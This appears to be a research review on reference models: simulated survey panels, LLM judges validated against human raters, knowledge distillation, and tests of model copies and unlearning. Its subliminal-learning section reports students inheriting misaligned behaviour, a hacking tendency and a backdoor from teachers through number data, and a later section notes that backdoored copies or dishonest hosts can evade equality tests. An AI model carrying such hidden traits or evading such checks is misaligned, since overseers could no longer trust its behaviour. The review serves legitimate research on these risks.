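Improving accuracy on individuals can worsen the match to the population, and vice versa. Suppose 60% of a population answers yes and a model knows nothing about the individuals. Predicting yes for everyone is right 60% of the time but gives a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.40. Assigning yes at random to 60% of people gives the right distribution but is right only 52% of the time on average. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*,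 found that gains in individual accuracy could coincide with a worse match to the population. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models reproduced the overall spread of answers fairly well but predicted individuals no better than simple statistical methods, and usually worse.

Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, showed that models can match published totals without simulating individual people. Doudkin created panels of up to 500 simulated people, each described by four demographic attributes, and had them tick every answer that applied. About 22% of real US respondents had visited an emergency room, but none of the simulated respondents from two of the five models had. Asking the same models directly for the population's percentages gave an average error of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the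 panels, and was more accurate in all nine comparisons. The result is unfavorable to synthetic panels, in which Doudkin declares a commercial interest.

Matching the answers to each question separately also doesn't show whether a model captures how those answers are related. Suppose half of a population supports higher taxes and half supports stricter immigration rules. These could be the same people or entirely different people, and the two distributions would be the same either way. SimBench scores each question separately, as do Bang and colleagues, who warn that simulators can distort correlations between questions and advise using real people to study those correlations.

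### The size of experimental effects

Social scientists often want to know how much a change in conditions affects people's answers. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used three models to repeat an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some participants also saw an AI-generated label assessing each headline. The labels significantly shifted the ratings of people and of all three models. The labels explained about 0.3% of the variance in people's ratings, 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 16.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model. A researcher using Llama would have correctly concluded that the labels had an effect, but greatly overestimated its size.

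Models can also produce effects where people show none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of 156 studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

More capable models can still give answers that vary too little. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compared simulated and real participants in 15 social science studies using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The average error in d was 0.80 for a mid-sized open model and between 1.25 and 3.90 for three frontier models. Too small a spread among simulated participants can cause errors like these. If two groups' averages differ by 0.5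 and the spread is 1, d is 0.5, but if the spread shrinks to 0.25, d rises to 2. In one of the studies, the frontier models' answers did not vary at all within a condition.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models using a 2010 experiment on how promotions affect purchases of instant noodles. The experiment was unpublished, so its results are unlikely to be in the models' training data. The paper compares the models with a baseline that ignores the promotions and predicts the distribution of all the human answers combined. Several models beat this baseline at predicting which brand people would choose. None beat it at predicting how many packs people would buy, where the best model's Wasserstein distance was 1.47 packs and the baseline's was 0.64. The baseline is much harder to beat than a uniform guess because it already contains the typical spread of human answers.

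### When simulated respondents have been useful

Hullman and colleagues consider simulations useful for exploratory work, such as finding flaws in a questionnaire or choosing which experiment to run on people. To test a hypothesis, they recommend correcting the simulation with human data. Suppose a model predicts 60% support for a policy across a large simulated sample. For a smaller random sample of real people, it predicts 58% support, but only 50% support the policy. Subtracting this 8-point error from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 52%. The correction removes the model's bias on average if the real people are representative of the larger sample, and the estimate can be more precise than one from the real people alone.

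Simulated answers can also supplement a small poll. Bang and colleagues averaged real and simulated results, weighting the simulated results by the number of real respondents they were equivalent to. In their tests, adding results from a combination of models made a poll of 20 people equivalent to one of 43, and a poll of 100 equivalent to one of 123. The gain is about the same number of respondents whatever the size of the poll, so it matters little for a poll of 1,000 people.

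The largest gains came from using a poll's overall result to estimate the views of subgroups. If a model predicts 50% support overall and 60% among young people, but real overall support is 42%, a researcher can keep the predicted gap of 10 points and estimate 52% for young people. This works because a model's errors for a subgroup and for the whole population tend to be similar. For Claude Fable 5.2, this method raised the value of a subgroup prediction from the equivalent of 27 respondents to 116. Putting the real overall result in the prompt raised it to 163. Using the overall result as the prediction for every subgroup was equivalent to only 15 respondents.

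When a recent poll exists, it is much better than a simulation. For questions that pollsters had repeated within five weeks, the earlier result was as informative as a sample of 286 respondents, while models without real data were as informative as samples of 18 to 86.

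## Judge models scored by agreement with human raters

Researchers also use language models, called judges, to grade other models' answers in place of people. Human grading is slow and expensive, and a simple program can't grade a summary or a piece of medical advice because there is no answer key to check it against.

Before relying on a judge model, researchers usually compare its ratings with human ratings. They collect several human ratings of each answer in a test set and merge them into one reference label, commonly the majority choice or the median. They score the judge by how closely its ratings match these labels, so the reference is the pooled opinion of a panel.

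### Raw agreement, correlation and consistency

Raw agreement, the share of identical verdicts, is easy to misread when most answers are good. Suppose a judge and a rater each accept 90 of 100 answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is only (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, and the judge has rejected just 2 of the 10 answers that the rater rejected. A judge that accepted everything would have a higher raw agreement, 90%, and a kappa of 0.

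Real judges can have this weakness. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 language models assess feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty Python programs. The judges recognized over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with a perfect grader 89% of the time if 90% of the feedback were correct, and about 60% of the time if half were correct. Its kappa would be low in both cases, at 0.25 and 0.21, but kappa also depends on the mix and would be only 0.08 if 99% of the feedback were correct. The two rates are more informative than raw agreement or kappa.

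When the ratings are scores, researchers often report a correlation, which can be perfect even if the judge marks every answer 0.3 points too low. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judges with three expert annotators on 1,994 answers. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of those also agreed with the individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.801), or better.

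Four of the 27 judge models exceeded the human range, with kappas of up to 0.813. Han and colleagues think this could mean either that these judges are more reliable than people or that they oversimplify. A judge that always gives the most typical rating can exceed the range, because each annotator makes slips that the others don't share. The range is also uncertain because it comes from only three pairs of annotators.

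A judge model may score answers consistently and still disagree with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score each of 300 answers three times. Llama-3-8B gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. The nine human raters had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so disagreement among them can't explain the models' low correlations.

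### How closely judges match medical experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used judges for tasks such as assessing diagnoses, clinical notes and advice to patients. Raw agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies that reported it. One study reported a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 for the same data.

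Judge models tended to agree most with human raters on narrow questions with explicit criteria. Agreement was 0.89 for checks of individual facts in hospital records and 0.73 for ratings of mental-health counseling.

High agreement with human raters on one set of items may not carry over to another. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78, but it fell to 0.24 on concepts that the researchers had perturbed. The review's range of 0.59 to 0.88 does not include the lower figure, so it is little help in predicting how judges perform on altered items. This omission is serious if the judge is meant to catch unusual errors.

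The choice of human reference can matter as much as the choice of items. In another study, a judge model's agreement with experts was 0.83 when it had to match at least one of them and 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

### When several ratings are reasonable

Raters sometimes disagree because more than one rating is reasonable. A comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and a single rater may think both ratings are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Many rating tasks hide it by using forced choice, which makes the rater pick one option. With a response set, the rater instead marks every option that could reasonably apply.

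Forced choice can make the worse judge look better. Suppose all the raters think a comment could be either toxic or harmless, and they pick "harmless" when they have to choose. Judge A also accepts both ratings but picks "toxic" when it has to choose. Judge B accepts only "harmless". On forced choices, B agrees with the raters and A doesn't, even though A accepts the same ratings they do. A moderator who wants to remove every comment that could reasonably count as toxic would be better off with A.

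Collecting more forced choices doesn't show how many raters would accept each rating. Suppose 20% of raters accept only "toxic", 50% accept only "harmless" and 30% accept both. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, 35% of all raters will pick "toxic". The same percentage would pick it if 35% accepted only "toxic" and 65% only "harmless", even though half of the raters accept "toxic" in the first case and only 35% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues proved that, under their model of how people choose, researchers can recover which ratings raters accept from forced choices only if the task determines which option raters pick when they accept more than one rating. A "maybe" option for comments that fit both ratings would meet this condition.

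They then tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They picked the best judge according to various agreement measures, then checked how well it did at practical jobs such as deciding which outputs to filter. Judges picked by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those picked using response sets. On one toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by forced-choice agreement, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which ranked second from last.

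These losses depend partly on an assumption about how often a rater who picked the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate this rate because the human data contained only forced choices. They varied it across the range they had measured in the models, which was about 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. When the rate was below roughly 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure picked judges almost as good as those picked using response sets. The experiment therefore shows that using forced choices can lead to selecting a much worse judge, but it does not show how much worse that judge would be with real response sets.

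They prefer to tell raters what to do when several ratings are reasonable. If that is impossible, they recommend collecting response sets and comparing how often people and the judge include each option. Response sets may take raters more effort and so cost more to collect. Researchers who already have forced choices can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use it to estimate response sets for the rest. In the experiments, doing this with 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. With forced choices alone, it is usually best to compare the full distributions of answers, using KL divergence, instead of the majority labels.

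### Pooled labels and judges that seem to beat people

Pooling ratings causes a separate problem, even when each item has one right rating and people miss it only by chance. Suppose each person's ratings contain equal amounts of signal and noise. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.50, but one person's ratings correlate at about 0.65 with the average of five others, because averaging removes much of the noise. A judge as noisy as a person would also score about 0.65 against the panel's average. Anyone who compared this with the 0.50 between individuals would wrongly conclude that the judge was better than a person.

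He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, looked for this error in three benchmarks for judges of software work. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and can handle ordered ratings and more than two raters. For a fair comparison, they held out each human rater in turn and compared that person's ratings with the median of the others'.

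Nine people rated 124 pieces of code for readability. Mistral Large's agreement with their pooled label was 0.28, higher than the raters' agreement with one another, which was 0.23. A fairer comparison is with a held-out rater, whose agreement with the label pooled from the other raters was 0.40. By that measure the model did worse than a human rater, though the difference was not statistically significant.

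A second benchmark contains 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to code. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. On the half with the most disagreement, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.40. A held-out rater scored 0.57, and GPT-4's lead of 0.06 was not significant. Over all the messages, GPT-4 scored 0.75 and the held-out rater scored 0.78.

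Looking only at disputed items gives the judge another advantage. Items count as disputed because these particular raters disagreed about them, so the raters' measured agreement on those items is bound to be low, while the judge's ratings played no part in the selection. To measure this effect, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and selected disputed items based on the other raters' disagreement.

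They ran this control on the third benchmark, in which people rated summaries of code. GPT-4-turbo had originally beaten the human baseline by 0.43 on content ratings for disputed summaries of Python code. In the control, the human "judge" beat the baseline by 0.39, and GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same summaries against the same raters, beat it by 0.30. So its original lead is not evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than a person does.

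Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges. On the reasons given in commit messages, they scored 0.60 to 0.64, well below GPT-4's 0.75. He and colleagues reused the prompts that had worked best for the older judges, which may have put the newer models at a disadvantage.

The proposed overall score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, is 1 for a judge that is as close to the human raters as they are to each other, and 0 for a scorer that draws ratings at random from the raters' overall distribution. Each item is weighted by how much closer the raters are to each other than the random scorer is to them. Suppose all five ratings on a five-point scale are equally common. If three raters all give an item a 5, the random scorer is off by 2 points on average, so the item has a weight of 2. If they give it 1, 3 and 5, they are further from each other than the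 random scorer is from them, so the item has no weight.

This weighting makes sense when disagreement is noise. But it gives little weight to items with several reasonable ratings, where Guerdan et al. want a judge to reproduce the full range of human opinion. He et al. advise reporting separate results for each level of consensus alongside the score, and keeping human reviewers for disputed items.

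### When the judge becomes the reference

After validation, a judge's verdicts become other models' benchmark scores. If the judge relies on its own knowledge instead of an answer key, those scores partly measure how similar a model's answers are to the judge's.

Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and it marks other models' answers as correct only when they match its own. Model A gives 60 correct answers, all to questions the judge gets right, and repeats 15 of the judge's mistakes. Model B gives 75 correct answers, 10 of them to questions the judge gets wrong, and repeats none of the judge's mistakes. The judge gives A a score of 75 and B a score of 65, although B's accuracy is 15 points higher. The judge is therefore the benchmark's reference system, even if the benchmark's makers call the score accuracy.

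Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether real judges favor models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), extends error consistency, which treats two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong. CAPA distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probability each model gives to every option. For one question, the observed agreement is

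Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the two models' probabilities for option o. This is the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew one at random from its probabilities. CAPA averages it over all the questions and corrects it for chance as kappa does. If every question has m options, the agreement expected by chance is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answers. For two models that average 0.7 on four-option questions, this is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a CAPA of 0.25.

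The CAPA formula assumes that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two models could have a positive CAPA without sharing any training data or methods.

Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult problems in 14 fields. They had 39 models answer each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. From the multiple-choice answers, they calculated each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judge models, measured by CAPA. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The correlation between the marks a judge gave the models and their similarity to that judge averaged 0.84.

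In one case, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Qwen2.5-7B had the lower multiple-choice accuracy, at 41% compared with 51% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Accuracy accounts for part of the correlation, because a more accurate model tends both to resemble a capable judge and to deserve higher scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained significant for all nine judges. The pattern also appeared in models from outside the judge's own family, so excluding the judge from a leaderboard does not solve the problem.

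They acknowledge they have not shown that similarity causes the higher marks. To show this, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. Their control also relies on multiple-choice accuracy, so some of the favored models may have written better free-text answers than their multiple-choice results suggest.

Li and colleagues describe the same risk in medicine. A judge from the GPT family may miss errors in text by another GPT model because both have the same knowledge gaps. They did not measure this effect, but 90 of the 134 studies in their review used an OpenAI model as a judge.

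A judge's marks can also depend on whether it sees the graded system's answer. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had three models judge systems that decide whether two database entries refer to the same thing. When the judges could see the system's decision, their scores for separating correct decisions from incorrect ones ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

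When the same models instead decided for themselves whether the entries matched, they reached 0.98 to 1.00 on the pairs from one system with distinctive names, though many of the non-matching pairs were random and therefore easy. Asking the judge for its own answer first keeps the system's decision from influencing it, but a grade based on that answer explicitly measures agreement with the judge.

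Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. In the healthcare review, panels of different models were among the judges closest to the experts, and one panel of three reached an agreement of 0.90. However, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, compared only models from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

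Errors in the answer key could explain some of this trend, because where the key is wrong, the best models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong for it. If the rest of the trend is real, a panel of strong judges provides fewer independent opinions than its size suggests.

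## Matching a teacher model

In distillation, engineers train a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, which serves as the reference. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, whereas accuracy is how often the student is right.

### Output probabilities and fidelity

An ordinary image classifier learns from labels such as "cat", while a distilled student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every option, such as 0.90 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.01 for truck. These probabilities carry more information than the label because they show that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck. Engineers often soften them with a temperature τ, raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At τ = 2 the example becomes roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, which gives the teacher's probabilities for unlikely options more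 influence on the student's training.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured fidelity in two ways. Top-choice agreement is the share of inputs on which the teacher and student give the highest probability to the same option. KL divergence compares all the probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_j ln(p_j / q_j)

where p_j is the teacher's probability for option j and q_j is the student's. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical, and it becomes large when the student nearly rules out an option that the teacher considers likely. Researchers average it over the test inputs.

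Agreement and KL divergence can rank two students in opposite orders. Suppose a teacher gives cat 51% and dog 49%. A student that gives cat 49% and dog 51% makes a different top choice, but its KL divergence from the teacher is 0.0008. A student that gives cat 99% and dog 1% makes the same top choice as the teacher, but its KL divergence is 1.57.

A student's accuracy doesn't determine its fidelity to the teacher either. A teacher and student that are each right on 90% of inputs can agree on as few as 80% if they never make a mistake on the same input.

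High agreement can also be a side effect of accuracy. Stanton and colleagues describe three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 75% model must agree with the 95% model on at least 70% of inputs, while the 55% model can agree with it on at most 60%. The 75% model therefore looks like the better copy, even though neither model was trained to copy the 95% model. To control for this, Stanton and colleagues trained another student in the same way on a different teacher and measured how well it agreed with the original teacher.

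### Why students fall short of their teachers

Distillation worked well on the easy task of reading handwritten digits, where a small network reached over 99% agreement with a teacher of the same design. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, a larger network called ResNet-56 stayed below 80% agreement with a teacher that was also a ResNet-56, even after Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images to its training data.

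With more images, the student agreed more with its teacher but became less accurate. It had started out more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it did not copy all the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was a more accurate ensemble of three networks, students that matched it more closely were slightly more accurate.

A lack of capacity can't explain the mismatch, because a student with the teacher's design could have exactly the same weights. Better training data didn't solve it either. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best of many ways of varying the images gave only 86% agreement. Students trained to copy an unrelated teacher often matched the ensemble nearly as well, which means much of that agreement was not specific to the teacher.

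The main obstacle was the training process, which failed to make students match the teacher even on the training images. With a smaller network, ResNet-20, the student agreed with the teacher on 79% of those images after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started 37.5% of the way to the teacher's weights reached nearly 100% agreement, while those that started 25% of the way converged to a different and worse solution.

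### When closer matching goes with better performance

These results came mostly from students with as much training data as their teachers. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of data and trained pairs of identical students, one on the teacher's outputs and one on the correct labels. With all of the CIFAR-100 training data, the label-trained student reached 74% accuracy and distillation added 2 percentage points. With a tenth of the data, the label-trained student reached 35% and distillation added 25 points.

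Across dataset sizes, the gain in accuracy rose with the gain in fidelity, though fidelity never reached 100%. This fits the earlier results, since a student with plenty of data has little to learn from an equally good teacher and may pick up its mistakes, while a student with little data benefits from copying a teacher trained on far more. But part of the correlation is automatic, because any student that becomes more accurate will tend to agree more with an accurate teacher. Comparing the student with one trained by a different teacher, as Stanton and colleagues did, would show how much of the correlation is automatic.

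Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found little link between a student language model's performance and its fidelity, meaning its agreement with the teacher. The students had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Distillation raised the average mathematics score by 10.4 points for the smallest Qwen student but by only 0.2 for the largest. The correlation between performance and fidelity was negative on all six mathematics tests, though significant on only two. It was not significant on any of the eight common-sense tests.

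Ramesh and colleagues appear to measure performance as the gain from distillation. If so, a negative correlation doesn't show that copying is harmful, since a student that already gives the teacher's answers has little left to gain. They also found that overlap in wording between the students' and teachers' reasoning was not significantly related to performance on any of the mathematics tests. This is only weak evidence about the reasoning itself, because the same reasoning can be worded differently.

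The teacher's outputs still mattered. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to them, one small student's mathematics score fell from 56% to 6%. In the two 2025 studies, Lanzillotta and colleagues mainly varied how much data a student had, while Ramesh and colleagues compared students and teachers of different sizes. Fidelity may predict the benefit of distillation when the amount of data varies, without predicting which student-teacher pair will benefit most.

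Training a student to match a teacher's outputs did not reliably make their representations match. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distillation made image classifiers' representations more similar to the teacher's, as measured by CKA. In language models, the distilled student's representations were often less similar to the teacher's than the label-trained student's were.

A student can also match the teacher's typical answers but give less varied ones. Engineers commonly train a student language model on one sampled answer per prompt, even if the teacher would give many. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that students trained this way had a narrower range of answers than their teacher. Training on several answers per prompt brought the students' range closer to the teacher's. The experiments used GPT-2 and a smaller version of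 it, and in another setup the student's range was about as wide as the teacher's, so the size of the problem in current models is uncertain.

### Copying style without ability

A student model may match its teacher on the features that people notice but differ on those that are harder to check. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, several groups trained open models on its answers, and some reported that these models were nearly as good. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Their main training set combined ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online with a public collection of ChatGPT's answers.

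About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, though judge models tend to give higher ratings to models similar to themselves. But on tests of factual knowledge, general knowledge and programming, the imitators were no more accurate than the models they had started from, and were sometimes less accurate.

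The models trained to imitate ChatGPT had learned its confident tone and tidy structure. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator each explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the imitator's was entirely wrong. Crowdworkers without expertise could easily miss such errors, so their ratings mostly measured similarity of style.

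Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 factual questions and answers similar to those in one of the tests, and training on these brought the imitator's accuracy on that test close to ChatGPT's. Broad imitation therefore failed partly because of what the training data covered and partly because the models were weak. Using a larger starting model helped far more than adding conversations.

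Later work showed that students can gain substantial reasoning ability from a teacher. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 outputs, mostly worked solutions, from its reasoning model R1. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in a US mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

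The student had a better starting point than the 2023 imitators, and its training data showed solutions step by step. DeepSeek had also discarded solutions that reached wrong answers. The student's results overturn the broad claim that imitation can't transfer ability, but they support the narrower finding that students improve on the tasks their training data cover.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

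A student can also become more like its teacher in ways that aren't apparent from its training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers, then train a student on the rest. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction. When researchers ask for its favorite animal, it often answers "cat".

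The effect can involve more than harmless preferences. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a student on number sequences from a teacher instructed to behave maliciously. After this training, 29.55% of the student's valid responses were misaligned. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students acquired better letter counting, a tendency to hack in a simulated task, and a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular trigger activates) from their teachers.

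Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for the role of the shared starting model. Suppose training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, while the student still has the original weights. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the table showing how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

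δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative for any input, so learning to continue the teacher's number lists can also move the student toward the teacher's preference for cats. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes the resulting theorem that, if the student and teacher start from the same model, a small enough imitation step on any data can't make the student worse by the measure the teacher was trained on. If the student starts from a different model, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

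The theorem covers only one small training step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the explanation still holds over many steps. The experiment used a digit classifier with three extra outputs unrelated to digits. The teacher learned to classify digits, and a student with the same initial weights was trained on images of pure noise to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. The student then classified real digits with 55% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

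In most training steps, the change that helped the student match the extra outputs also slightly improved its digit classification. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each change that improved classification, accuracy fell to 10%, but the KL divergence between student and teacher on the noise images followed nearly the same curve as before. Two students could therefore match the teacher equally well on the training inputs even though only one had learned to classify digits.

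In a similar experiment, *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) gradually varied how much of the teacher's initial weights the student shared. The student's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the CKA between its representations and the teacher's. By contrast, Stanton and colleagues found that sharing initial weights slightly raised CKA but made no difference to how often student and teacher agreed on photographs. The difference makes sense because their students learned the classes directly from the teacher's answers to photographs, whereas a student trained on noise could learn about digits only through the shared weights.

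It is less clear how the effect works in language models. In one account, the teacher's instruction acts as a steering vector, a fixed addition to the model's activations that pushes it toward a trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested 16 animals on three models. Students generally picked up preferences for the same animals whose vectors changed a model's stated preferences. Liu and colleagues found that how strongly a single example reflected the teacher's instruction correlated only weakly with its effect on the student (0.05 to 0.27). After 200 training steps on groups of such examples, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.85, which suggests that many tiny effects add up.

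The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models with the standard method, and none for a more complex statement such as "AI is superior to humans". Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer when the teacher and student were different models. Preferences did pass between different models in a related experiment that used ordinary text instead of numbers, but later work traced this to subtle hints left in the text.

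In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) showed that the result also depends on the prompt. A student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same standard introduction as the training. Without that introduction, it mentioned them in 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and they concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

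*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the second conclusion was wrong. With about 26,000 number sequences, a student named cats 87% of the time when trained with the smallest LoRA, and 3% of the time when all its weights were trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. Feng and colleagues suggest that the hidden preference is a simple way to fit the teacher's data, and that limiting the student's freedom or adding data favors simple solutions. Inspecting the training data alone therefore can't establish what a student will learn from it.

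### Checking a copy against the original

Companies that host open models sometimes compress them to save money, for example through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Customers then want to know whether the copy still behaves like the original. Accuracy is a poor check because answers that change from right to wrong can cancel out those that change from wrong to right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found many of these flips in compressed models with nearly unchanged accuracy, and recommended measuring flips and KL divergence as well.

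A customer who can't see the copy's probabilities has to compare samples of its text. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Its preferred statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, is based on the similarity between pairs of answers:

MMD² = (similarity within the original's answers) + (similarity within the copy's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

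Each term is the average similarity between pairs of answers. A simple measure of similarity counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. If the averages are 0.40, 0.44 and 0.35, MMD² is 0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.14. It should be close to 0 if the models are identical. Researchers can check the test by altering a model and seeing whether the test detects the change, much as in model recovery. *Model Equality Testing* tested 31 commercially hosted versions of four Llama models and found that 11 had different output distributions from the weights Meta had released.

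*DiFR* (2025) describes another test. The tester takes one answer from the hosted copy and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the original, then ranks them by the probability the original assigns to their words. If the models are the same, the hosted answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. This test requires access to the original's probabilities, while MMD needs only text. *DiFR*'s own method compares outputs generated with the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Matching models should then produce almost the same text, so chance accounts for much less of the variation, but the host has to agree to use a known seed.

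None of these tests can fully certify a copy. A test with few samples may miss a serious difference, and one with very many may detect a difference too small to matter. A copy could match the original on every test prompt and differ on others, as a model with a backdoor would. A dishonest host could recognize the test prompts and send them to the original. If a model's weights are secret, outsiders have no trusted original to run.

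### Scoring unlearning against a retrained model

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private information, without retraining the whole model. The natural reference is a model trained without that data. Unusually low confidence in the correct answer can reveal that the model was once trained on it, so checking that the model now answers badly isn't enough.

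TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes this reference model practical to train by using invented facts. It contains 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. The researchers train one model on all 200 authors, then use an unlearning method to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They train the reference model only on the remaining authors. They then calculate a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author. This is the average probability a model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a correct one, after adjusting for length.

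The benchmark then compares the two models' distributions of truth ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The "forget quality" is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the distributions were the same. A separate score measures how well the model still answers other questions, since a method could otherwise succeed by damaging the whole model.

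A p-value is an awkward similarity score because it depends on the number of questions. The test for forgetting 1% of the authors has only 40 questions, so a model can pass at the usual 5% threshold with a gap of up to about 0.30. With the 400 questions used for forgetting 10%, a gap of about 0.10 is enough to fail. A pass on the smaller test is much weaker evidence that the data are gone.

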